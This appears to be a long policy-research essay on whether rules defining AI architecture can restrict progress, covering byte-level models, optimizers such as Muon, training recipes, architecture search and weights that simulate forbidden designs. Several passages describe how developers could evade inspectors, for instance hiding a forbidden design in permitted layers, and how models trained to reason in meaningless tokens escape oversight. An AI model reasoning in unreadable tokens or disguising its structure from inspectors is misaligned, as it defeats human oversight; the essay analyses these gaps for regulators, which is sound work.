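Minixhofer and colleagues made Bolmo by converting the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They kept its transformer layers and added small recurrent networks before and after them. They first trained only the new parts, on 9.8 billion tokens, and then the whole model, on 39.3 billion. They estimate that this is less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget.

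| Test category | Olmo 3 | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and characters | 56.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 66.3 | 65.5 |

Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the losses to additional training in general, not to the switch to bytes. Some of the gain in spelling came from exercises they added to the data.

Bolmo could also reuse Olmo 3's post-training. Its developers took a version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions, subtracted the base model's weights, and added the difference to the matching layers of Bolmo. Without further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, slightly above the Olmo 3 version's 66.9%. A company that converted an approved model this way would not have to repeat all of its post-training.

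Plain byte models may also be more competitive than they appeared in H-Net's comparison. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, improved the training method and found that byte-level models predicted text better than tokenized models with the same number of parameters, but worse than tokenized models trained with the same compute. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (2026) reports that the extra compute needed for bytes largely stops being a disadvantage as models grow if they write one byte after another, but not if they are diffusion models.

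### Moving work into the network or out of it

Pagnoni and colleagues run their uncertainty model while loading the data and call this step "preprocessing". The model is a 14-layer transformer, and the finished system still needs it to decide where patches start. If a rule covered only the main network, nobody would inspect the uncertainty model. A company could then replace it with a much larger model that also passed the main network a vector for each patch, and call all of it data loading.

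Excluding only programs without learned weights wouldn't settle this, because a byte-pair vocabulary is also learned from data, and Pagnoni and colleagues note that a lookup table can replace an uncertainty model with a short enough view of the text. It would be better to regulate everything between the raw text input and the raw text output, and to exempt programs that only cut text into pieces. The positions of the cuts can still carry some information, but at most one bit per byte.

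Bolmo shows the opposite problem, because it counts as a new architecture at level 3 even though the text is divided almost exactly as before and most of the test scores barely changed. It counts as new because of the recurrent networks and a component that places boundaries by comparing neighboring bytes. This component learned to copy Olmo 3's tokenizer with more than 99% accuracy. Minixhofer and colleagues mention that they could have kept the original tokenizer to divide prompts. That step would then have stayed outside the network.

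A plain byte model can also learn to segment text without a dedicated component for doing so. Wang and colleagues averaged the vectors of about four bytes at a time in seven of a trained byte model's 28 layers, and the model's scores stayed close to the original. The same change badly damaged a tokenized model. The byte model had apparently learned to collect information about each piece of text at a few positions. An inspector could not see this in the computation graph.

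Switching to bytes can provide some of the benefit of looping a model's layers. Wang and colleagues found that running a tokenized model's layers four times closed most of its gap to a byte model in bits per byte. A company that could not loop its layers could switch to bytes instead to get more computation per word. That would be better for oversight, because the byte model writes a piece of text after each pass.

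### Tokens with no human meaning

Suppose a developer adds 1,000 tokens to a model's vocabulary. They might be common Thai syllables, which let Thai text be written in fewer tokens, or they might be tokens with no assigned meaning that the developer trains the model to reason with. Both changes add 1,000 rows to the same matrices, so a structural rule treats them alike. Redwood Research's clause against expanding the output space distinguishes them, because it treats only the second model's reasoning as unreadable.

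| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tokenizer, same vocabulary size | Same | Same | Same | Unchanged |
| Larger vocabulary | New | Same, if it counts as a size | Same | Almost unchanged |
| Plain bytes | New | Same, if vocabulary counts as a size | Same | About two steps more per layer |
| Learned boundaries | New | New | New | Somewhat higher |
| Reasoning in meaningless tokens | New | Same, if vocabulary counts as a size | Same | Multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |

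A developer could train a model to reason with tokens that are already in its vocabulary but went unused in pre-training, without changing the graph, the sizes or the tokenizer. Redwood Research notes that some tokens go unused for technical reasons, so its clause requires only that virtually all tokens have a human meaning. To catch such training, an examiner would have to compare the tokens the model writes while reasoning with those that appeared in its pre-training data.

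## Optimizers, hyperparameters and training curricula

A developer can keep every layer, size and token of a vetted design and still change how the model learns. The successor in the opening example uses a new optimizer. A structural rule at any level would allow that change, because the optimizer isn't part of the released model's computation graph. So how much a rule on architecture can restrict depends on how much developers can gain by changing the training recipe alone.

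### What an optimizer does

The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The size of the change is the size of the weight's gradient (the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes) multiplied by the learning rate, one of the settings that engineers call hyperparameters.

AdamW, the default for nearly a decade, sets the step for each weight separately:

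$$m\leftarrow \beta m+(1-\beta)\,g,\qquad v\leftarrow \gamma v+(1-\gamma)\,g^2$$

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\Bigl(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}+\lambda W\Bigr)$$

Here *g* is the gradient, *m* its running average, *v* the running average of its square, η the learning rate and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. β and γ, both slightly below one, set how slowly the two averages change. The weight decay λ shrinks every weight a little at each step. Dividing by √*v* makes the steps about as large for weights with small gradients as for weights with large ones.

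Muon, an optimizer from 2024, updates a whole matrix of weights at once. It keeps a running average of the gradients, which is also a matrix and stretches vectors more in some directions than in others. Muon sets all of the stretching factors to one and uses the resulting matrix as its step.

Suppose the gradient for a small matrix stays the same for many steps:

$$g=\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\3&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{AdamW's step}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{Muon's step}\propto\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

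The gradient scales the direction (1, 1) by 8 and the direction (1, −1) by 2. AdamW's step scales them by 2 and 0, so the weaker direction drops out of the update. Muon's step scales both by 1.

Muon also stores one running average where Adam stores two, which halves the optimizer's memory, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). Developers still use AdamW for embeddings and some other weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon.

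### How much faster Muon trains a model

*Muon* (2025), an early paper on combining the Muon optimizer with latent attention and mixture-of-experts, reports that Muon needed 48% to 52% as much computation as AdamW to reach any given loss.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested such claims by training one design, Llama 2's, with eleven optimizers, each carefully tuned. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Many earlier comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

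Part of the decline at larger sizes seems to come from weight decay. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. Even at 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20% to 30% more training text to match Muon with Hyperball. The paper also cites a public contest that fixes the model and the data and lets entrants change the optimizer. AdamW took 5,625 steps to reach the target loss, and the fastest reported entry took 3,125.

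Muon's advantage also appears in larger models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, trained on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, without spikes, although it processed twice as much text per update. But *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that AdamW was ahead on small language models when the researchers compared the optimizers by training time instead of by amount of data, because Muon's calculations took over half of that time. Better code can probably remove most of this overhead, since earlier work reported it as below 10%.

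A gain of 10% to 30% is useful to a company but smaller than a year of ordinary progress, so a rule that left only the choice of optimizer free would still slow developers considerably.

### Optimizers also change what a model learns

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that an optimizer affects what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. A network's design determines which functions it could represent, but training reaches only some of them, and the optimizer partly determines which. An authority may therefore need to consider the optimizer when judging whether safety evidence carries over.

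Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits, one version after another, always from the same starting weights. Networks trained with Shampoo, which like Muon accounts for how weights in a matrix interact, forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with AdamW. The Shampoo networks' internal vectors also occupied fewer dimensions. In a second test, they trained a network on the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, the network ended up accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate didn't help. They offer these tests as illustrations, and the size of the effect in a language model can't be inferred from such small networks.

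Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, from language models, in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. They pre-trained models of 30 to 600 million parameters with either Muon or AdamW, then trained them further on mathematics, music or instructions, in about 29,000 runs. Muon always gave the lower pre-training loss. But with enough pre-training data, the AdamW models did better after the further training, because they lost less of what they had learned in pre-training as they learned the new task. On one mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pre-training tokens per parameter in the smallest models and at 10 in the largest.

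A limit on pre-training loss would therefore sometimes restrict the model that adapts less well. The result also matters for safety because further training can weaken a model's refusals. If some optimizers leave models more prone to forgetting, two models with identical graphs could lose their refusals at different rates. Li and colleagues did not test refusals, so this possibility still needs to be checked.

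### One change written two ways

Pascanu and colleagues also describe a method that developers could write either as a new architecture or as a new optimizer. The method, power-propagation, makes many weights end up near zero so that a developer can delete them. In a simplified version for positive weights, it replaces each weight θ with the square of another number φ and trains φ. By the chain rule, a small step of gradient descent on φ changes θ by

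$$\Delta\theta\approx 2\varphi\,\Delta\varphi=-2\varphi\,\eta\Bigl(2\varphi\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}\Bigr)=-4\eta\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

A weight of 1 therefore moves 100 times as far as a weight of 0.01 with the same gradient, and small weights hardly grow. But a developer could get the same effect without changing the model, by having the optimizer multiply each gradient by the size of its weight.

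An inspector who compared training graphs would find a new squaring operation in the first version and no new operation in the second. After training, the developer can square every φ and store the results as ordinary weights, so the two released models have the same graph. Deleting extra prediction heads before release likewise removes a difference that existed only during training.

### Designs and optimizers that depend on each other

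Architecture is also hard to separate from the training recipe. Developers often can't change one without changing the other, because parts of a modern transformer exist mainly to keep training stable.

**Attention scores.** During training, the products of queries and keys can grow until one token takes nearly all the attention. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes how this causes sudden spikes in the gradients. One remedy normalizes each query and key before comparing them, which adds an operation to the graph. Another, QK-Clip, changes the weights without changing the graph. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the scores grew under Muon, so its training program checks the largest score in each head every ten steps. If the score exceeds 100, the program shrinks that head's query and key weights. Halving both matrices would bring a score of 400 down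 to 100.

The two remedies address the same problem, but a strict structural rule would forbid the first and allow the second. Load balancing in mixture-of-experts models raised the same difficulty.

**Starting weights.** Each output of a layer is a weighted sum of many inputs. If a layer has 4,096 inputs of typical size 1, random starting weights need a typical size of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, to give outputs of typical size 1. Hyperball keeps the overall size of each matrix at its starting value throughout training. This is safe because normalization layers cancel most changes in the scale of the weights. Without those layers, fixing the size could prevent the network from representing some functions.

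**Learning rates.** AdamW moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. In a layer twice as wide, each output sums twice as many of these changes and can shift twice as far, so the learning rate has to fall by about half. Engineers make such adjustments with scaling rules called muP, and *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports that the rules for AdamW also work for Muon. PyTorch, a standard programming library, offers a version of Muon that multiplies the learning rate by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side. This factor rises from 12.8 to 14.3 when that side grows from 4,096 to 5,120. So even the widening that level 2 allows changes the optimizer's settings.

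| Change | Training graph | Released graph |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW to Muon | Same | Same |
| QK-Clip | Same | Same |
| Normalized queries and keys | New | New |
| Weights stored as squares in training | New | Same |

A rule that froze normalization and starting scale could in effect freeze the optimizer too, even if it did not cover optimizers explicitly. The developer might have to give up Muon or find a workaround such as QK-Clip. The usual kinds of normalization add few serial steps and no route for hidden reasoning, so an authority could avoid this problem by approving them in advance.

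### The same design with a new recipe

Image recognition provided an early example of how much training methods can improve a model. In *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou retrained ResNet, a well-known image network from 2015, with newer methods and made it considerably more accurate. Researchers had been comparing new designs with a ResNet that could have been trained better.

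In language models, the largest changes to the recipe concern data and reinforcement learning. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Training on the newest data took 12.0 times less computing power than training on the oldest to reach the same performance. The newest model recipe reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7, which covers optimizers, learning-rate schedules and starting weights as well as architecture. A freeze on architecture in 2019 would therefore have left most of the measured gain available.

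The models were small, trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, and the ten tests were fairly easy. Careful filtering of data may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from low-quality text too. Patel and Han also think the main benefit of better designs was to make much larger training runs possible, which their experiment could not measure.

The order of the data also matters, as the test with pairs of digits shows on a small scale. A planned order is called a curriculum. Developers often save high-quality text for the end of pre-training or for a separate stage called mid-training. Llama 3's developers, for example, used high-quality data while they lowered the learning rate at the end of pre-training. Changing the data order or the learning rate does not change the graph.

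Reinforcement learning has probably added more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that applying it to written reasoning likely produced the greatest single leap in AI performance in recent years. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is one example. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, which cost little compared with V3's pre-training.

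| Change to the recipe | Estimated gain in computing power | Models studied |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate for AdamW | Up to 2× | 0.1 billion parameters |
| Muon instead of AdamW | 1.1× to 1.4× | 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters |
| Data from 2025 instead of 2019 | 12× | Up to 10¹⁹ training operations |
| Training to reason at length | About 10× | Reasoning models, which cost more to run |

The last figure is a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg. The gains in the table should not be multiplied together, because they may overlap and the studies measured different things. But even one of the larger gains is enough to show that a rule that covered only architecture would leave a wide gap if its purpose were to slow progress.

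### Which innovations produced past gains

Over a longer period, architecture looks much more important. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much various innovations had reduced the computing power needed for pre-training by 2023. They started from the LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. By training small models and extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, they calculated a total gain of 3,360 times.

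| Innovation | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The last row includes mixture-of-experts, normalization, position encodings and other changes, but not better data or reinforcement learning.

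The effect of a freeze would have depended heavily on its date. A freeze in 2016 would have kept out the transformer and most of the gain, but by 2018 the transformer would have been on the approved list. Gundlach and colleagues found that newer activation functions, normalization, position encodings and learning-rate schedules together gave small transformers a gain of only 1.33 times. A 2018 freeze would also have blocked mixture-of-experts, for which they estimate a gain of about 2 times, though Forethought cites estimates of 7 and even 20. A rule on architecture therefore mainly guards against another rare change as large as the transformer.

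Such changes are hard to recognize early. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one, and the 352-fold figure is an extrapolation to much larger models. An authority that examined only a small prototype could therefore mistake a major new design for a modest improvement. AdamW's advantage over SGD, about 1.67-fold, showed little sign of growing with scale.

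The extrapolation is uncertain because the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25% lowers the total from 3,360 to 485 or raises it to 35,860. Epoch AI warns in *the least understood driver of ai progress* that different assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten.

### Why the order of credit matters

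Percentages like these also depend on which innovation gets credit first. Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57 times a year when they changed both data and model recipe, or about 15 times over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give 44. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, the credit can be divided in two ways:

| Order | Credit to data | Credit to model recipe |
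|---|---|---|
| Data first | 12.0× (92%) | 1.25× (8%) |
| Model recipe first | 4.0× (52%) | 3.7× (48%) |

The factors in each row multiply to 15, and both rows are correct. The gains overlap, and each row credits the overlap to whichever change comes first. Averaging the two orders gives data about 72% of the credit, but that split is only a convention.

Gundlach and colleagues found a related problem when they removed innovations from a modern transformer one at a time. The separate losses implied a combined gain of 3.55 times, but they measured a gain of only 1.33 times when they removed all the innovations together. They attribute the difference to the remaining modern parts working badly with an outdated one. Optimizers and designs depend on each other in the same way. The best LSTMs mostly used SGD or a similar method instead of Adam, while Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible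 to scale up a transformer trained with SGD in batches larger than 128.

Legislators should therefore be wary of claims that architecture accounts for a fixed percentage of progress. It is more useful to know how much developers could still gain if the architecture were frozen at a given date, which researchers can measure directly by experiment.

### How little computing power many innovations needed

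A rule could try to close the gap by restricting research on recipes too, but much of that research is hard to detect because it needs little computing power. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing power the original experiments needed. About half would have been possible under a limit of either the total computation used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips.

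Barnett classifies eight of the 36 as architecture and 12 as training methods, data or scaling laws. The other 16 make computation more efficient or spread it over many chips, often without changing the mathematical result. The boundary between architecture and training is unsettled. For example, Barnett counts a new base for rotary position encoding as architecture but the balancing bias in a mixture-of-experts router as training, although the released router still uses the bias.

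According to Barnett's figures, 24 of the innovations each needed less than 10²² operations for all their published experiments combined. MIRI's draft treaty would require no permission for a single training run below that size. The 24 include AdamW and the transformer, so small experiments are a problem for rules on architecture as well as rules on optimizers.

These figures leave out failed attempts and the later work of showing that an idea works in large models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that this later work is easier to detect because it needs far more computing power. An inspector at that stage could compare a new architecture with the approved graph, but would have to read the training code to find a new optimizer, and the data records to find a new curriculum.

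## Can weights do the work of a forbidden architecture?

A rule that restricts only the architecture lets developers choose any weights and any way of finding them. If a permitted network with suitable weights computes exactly the same function as a forbidden one, the ban seems pointless. This is the strongest theoretical argument against structural definitions, and it applies no matter how closely a rule compares graphs. For example, a dense layer is exactly equivalent to a mixture of always-active experts, and researchers have proved much broader results.

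### A convolution inside other layers

Many image networks use convolution, which slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the picture and applies the same weights everywhere. In a fully connected layer, every output has its own weight for every input. For a single row of pixels *x*, *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021) gives the two layers as

$$\text{convolution: } z_i=\sum_j w_{i-j}\,x_j,\qquad \text{fully connected: } z_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j$$

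In a convolution, the weight depends only on how far apart the input and output positions are, and it is zero beyond a short distance. A fully connected layer can copy this by repeating the filter's weights in the right places and setting the rest to zero. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbor turns the row (2, 5, 5, 1) into (3, 0, −4). So does this matrix:

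$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&1&0&0\\0&-1&1&0\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2\\5\\5\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\\-4\end{pmatrix}$$

The convolution stores two weights and the matrix stores 12. A rule that banned convolutions but allowed fully connected layers of any size would still allow every function that convolutions can compute.

Attention can reproduce a convolution too, as Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved. Their construction treats each pixel as a token and gives each attention head a fixed shift Δ, such as one pixel up and one to the left. The head's score for a pixel at shift δ is, up to a constant,

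$$-\alpha\,\lVert\delta-\Delta\rVert^2$$

As α grows, the head puts more of its attention on the pixel at its own shift, about 97% when α is 5 and 99.98% when α is 10. The head's value matrix then acts as the filter weights for that position. Nine heads cover a three-by-three-pixel filter, and the sum of their outputs is the convolution.

### Programs and learning algorithms in the weights

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), Giannou, Rajput and colleagues set a looped transformer's weights by hand so that it runs programs. The input holds the program, a memory and a scratchpad, and each pass through the layers carries out one instruction. One kind of instruction is enough for a general-purpose computer. It subtracts the number at one memory address from the number at a second, stores the result at the second, and jumps to a given instruction if the result is zero or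 less.

To add 3 and 4, the program starts with a spare memory cell that contains 0. It subtracts 3 from the cell, which leaves −3, and then subtracts −3 from 4, which gives 7. Each subtraction takes one pass through nine layers, and longer programs need more passes through the same nine layers. Other versions with 13 layers invert matrices or run gradient descent.

*Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) gives a similar construction with 23 looped layers and no attention. An authority that approved either loop without limiting the number of passes would in effect approve any algorithm that fits in the loop's memory, including a simulation of a forbidden network.

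Weights can also carry out a learning algorithm. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied models that receive a few examples in the prompt and must predict the answer for a new input. Suppose the examples are pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) and we fit a linear model *y* = *Wx*, starting from *W* = 0. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the prediction for a new input *x* is

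$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

This is also the formula for linear attention without a denominator, with keys *x*ᵢ, values *y*ᵢ and query *x*. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3, and η = 0.4, gradient descent moves *W* from 0 to 2, so the prediction is 6. The attention layer computes 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6), which is also 6.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear-attention layers on random problems of this kind, the layers ended up with these weights, apart from a difference in scale. Their experiments used small models and simple problems, and they expect the result to explain only part of how large models learn from a prompt.

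With test-time training, an inspector can at least find the weight updates in the code. Here the weights never change and the code contains only attention, so a structural rule can't distinguish a layer that runs a learning algorithm from one that doesn't.

### When training chooses the architecture

Architecture search automates the choice of design. Most methods pick one operation for each link in the network, train the result and compare it with others. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, instead put every candidate operation on each link at once and took a weighted average of their outputs:

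$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'}\exp(\alpha_{o'})}\,o(x)$$

Each α is an ordinary number that gradient descent adjusts. Suppose a link has two candidate operations, an approved one that outputs 4 for some input and a forbidden one that outputs 10.

| α, approved | α, forbidden | Share of forbidden operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.8% | 4.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 7.00 |
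| 0 | 4 | 98.2% | 9.89 |
| 0 | 10 | 99.995% | 9.9997 |

The computation graph is identical in every row, but the network changes from almost entirely the approved design to almost entirely the forbidden one. One of the candidates in DARTS is a "zero" operation that outputs nothing, so training can also remove links. The search space for image networks contained about 10¹⁸ designs, and an authority that approved the large network would have approved all of them.

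It is hard to say whether α belongs to the architecture or the recipe. Liu and colleagues call it an encoding of the architecture but add that it could be viewed as a special type of hyperparameter. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) describes the α values as weights that "effectively parametrize the network's architecture".

An inspector could see the forbidden operation in a list of candidates, but a search can leave the operation off that list. Attention can express convolutions, so *Pruning Self-attentions into Convolutional Layers in Single Path* (2021) fits all the candidates of its search inside attention layers.

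DARTS keeps the mixture only during the search. Liu and colleagues then selected the strongest operations, discarded the weights and trained the resulting network from scratch, so the final model had a conventional graph that an inspector could check. They also used separate data to set α. When they trained α together with the other weights on all the data, the best design they found misclassified 3.56% of test images, compared with 2.76% for the usual method and 3.29% for random search. Choosing a good architecture was therefore harder than adding weights to train.

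An authority could approve a mixed network only if it would approve every operation on every link. It would then have to examine a handful of operations instead of 10¹⁸ designs, though combinations of those operations could still cause problems.

### What written steps add

A transformer of fixed depth probably can't compute some functions, whatever its weights. For example, a model might read a list of instructions for rearranging five numbered cups in a row and have to give their final order. A person would follow the instructions one at a time, but a transformer that has to answer immediately uses the same number of layers for ten instructions as for ten million.

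*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. The cups are an example of a finite-state machine, which moves among a fixed set of states as it reads its input.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can solve |
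|---|---|
| None | At most problems in TC⁰, a class of circuits with fixed depth |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most problems that need memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | At least every finite-state machine |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer solves in such a number of steps |

The gap between no steps and *n* steps depends on a conjecture that the circuit class TC⁰ is smaller than the circuit class NC¹. The results for *n* or more steps also assume a slightly generalized form of normalization, which would count as a new design under a level 2 rule.

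*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a transformer of fixed depth can compute any circuit with *T* gates if it writes *T* steps. The researchers also trained transformers on four tasks, three of which seem to need many steps in sequence, including composing permutations like the cup rearrangements. Models that wrote out steps solved these three tasks once they had more than a few layers, while models that didn't needed a great many layers or failed.

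So a ban on loops or extra layers doesn't limit the total computation of a model that can write any number of tokens. But the model still has to pass its results through those tokens.

The simulation argument doesn't undermine a limit on opaque serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on this depth from a model's graph. The bound holds for every setting of the weights, so no choice of weights can give the model a longer hidden computation.

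### Whether ordinary training finds the weights

The main reply to the simulation argument is that training may not find the weights a network needs to compute something, even if those weights exist. Giannou and colleagues set their weights by hand, which they say has nothing in common with how developers train real language models.

d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network large enough to copy it exactly. The convolutional network classified about 72% of the test images correctly, while the fully connected one reached only 55% to 57.5%. It could have represented the better solution, but ordinary training didn't find it.

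They then gave the fully connected network different starting weights. When they copied these from an untrained convolutional network, with random filters and zeros elsewhere, accuracy rose to 62.5%. When they copied them from a convolutional network partway through training, after about 20 passes through the data, the fully connected network ended up slightly more accurate than the convolutional one. It also stayed close to a convolution, since the weights outside the filters' reach never exceeded 8% of the total by a standard measure of size, compared with about 97% in a fully connected network trained in the usual way.

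Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, compared more designs on the same photographs, training each for 4,000 passes through the data.

| Network | Weights at the start | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 million | 89.8% |
| Deep, local connections without shared weights | 3.42 million | 86.1% |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 million | 63.6% |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 million | 87.1% |
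| Shallow, fully connected | 256 million | 78.6% |
| Shallow, fully connected, new training method | 256 million | 85.2% |

The deep fully connected network had about 177 times as many weights as the convolutional one and was 26 points less accurate. Training it ten times as long didn't help. Most of the convolutional network's advantage came from connecting each unit only to nearby pixels, and less came from using the same weights at every position in the image.

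The new training method in the last row, β-LASSO, pulls every weight toward zero at each step and deletes the ones that become too small. It produced filters that covered small patches of the image, whereas ordinary training produced filters covering the whole image. The method has no built-in information about images and would work equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every picture in the same way. Yet it closed more than three-quarters of the gap between the shallow fully connected and convolutional networks. If a rule doesn't restrict the training recipe, a developer could use β-LASSO without permission.

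Attention layers seem to learn convolutions more readily. Cordonnier and colleagues trained a six-layer network with nine heads per layer, starting the heads at random positions. The heads moved into a grid around each pixel, much like a filter. The network matched a standard convolutional one at 93.8% accuracy with a similar number of weights, but it needed 6.2 billion operations instead of 1.1 billion, though better code could reduce that. The researchers had given the network a position encoding well suited to this pattern. With a learned encoding, the accuracy was 91.8%.

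Developers can also choose weights that give a model the structure of another architecture. *ConViT* (2021) describes attention layers whose starting weights make them act as convolutions, and *Transformed CNNs* (2021) describes turning trained convolutional layers into attention layers. A company barred from releasing a convolutional network could train one and then move its weights into a permitted design.

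More data may narrow the gap too. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) notes that convolutional networks do well on small datasets, while transformers, which have less built-in structure, need much more data but then perform extremely well on images. A structural rule might therefore be least restrictive for the companies with the most data.

### How far the argument reaches

The simulation argument defeats a structural definition meant to limit what models can compute, but not one meant to limit what developers can train with a given amount of compute. The estimated 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers, for example, is a saving in training compute. Developers confined to LSTMs would have missed that saving even if an LSTM with ideal weights could compute everything a transformer can.

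The image experiments used small networks, so the gap in language models could be much larger or smaller. The gap also depends on the training method. An authority that relied on a forbidden design being hard to imitate would have to repeat the comparison whenever training methods improved, using the best method available for each design.

Such a rule would also have to cover the training graph and the source of the starting weights. Otherwise a developer could train the forbidden design and release an exact copy in permitted layers. An inspector with access to the weights might recognize the copy by its pattern of zeros and repeated numbers. In one example from d'Ascoli and colleagues, a filter with nine weights becomes a matrix with 64 entries, of which 28 are zero and the other 36 repeat the same nine numbers. Further training makes the repeated numbers less alike, but in their experiments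 the entries that started at zero remained far smaller than the rest. A developer who expected the check could try to disguise the pattern.
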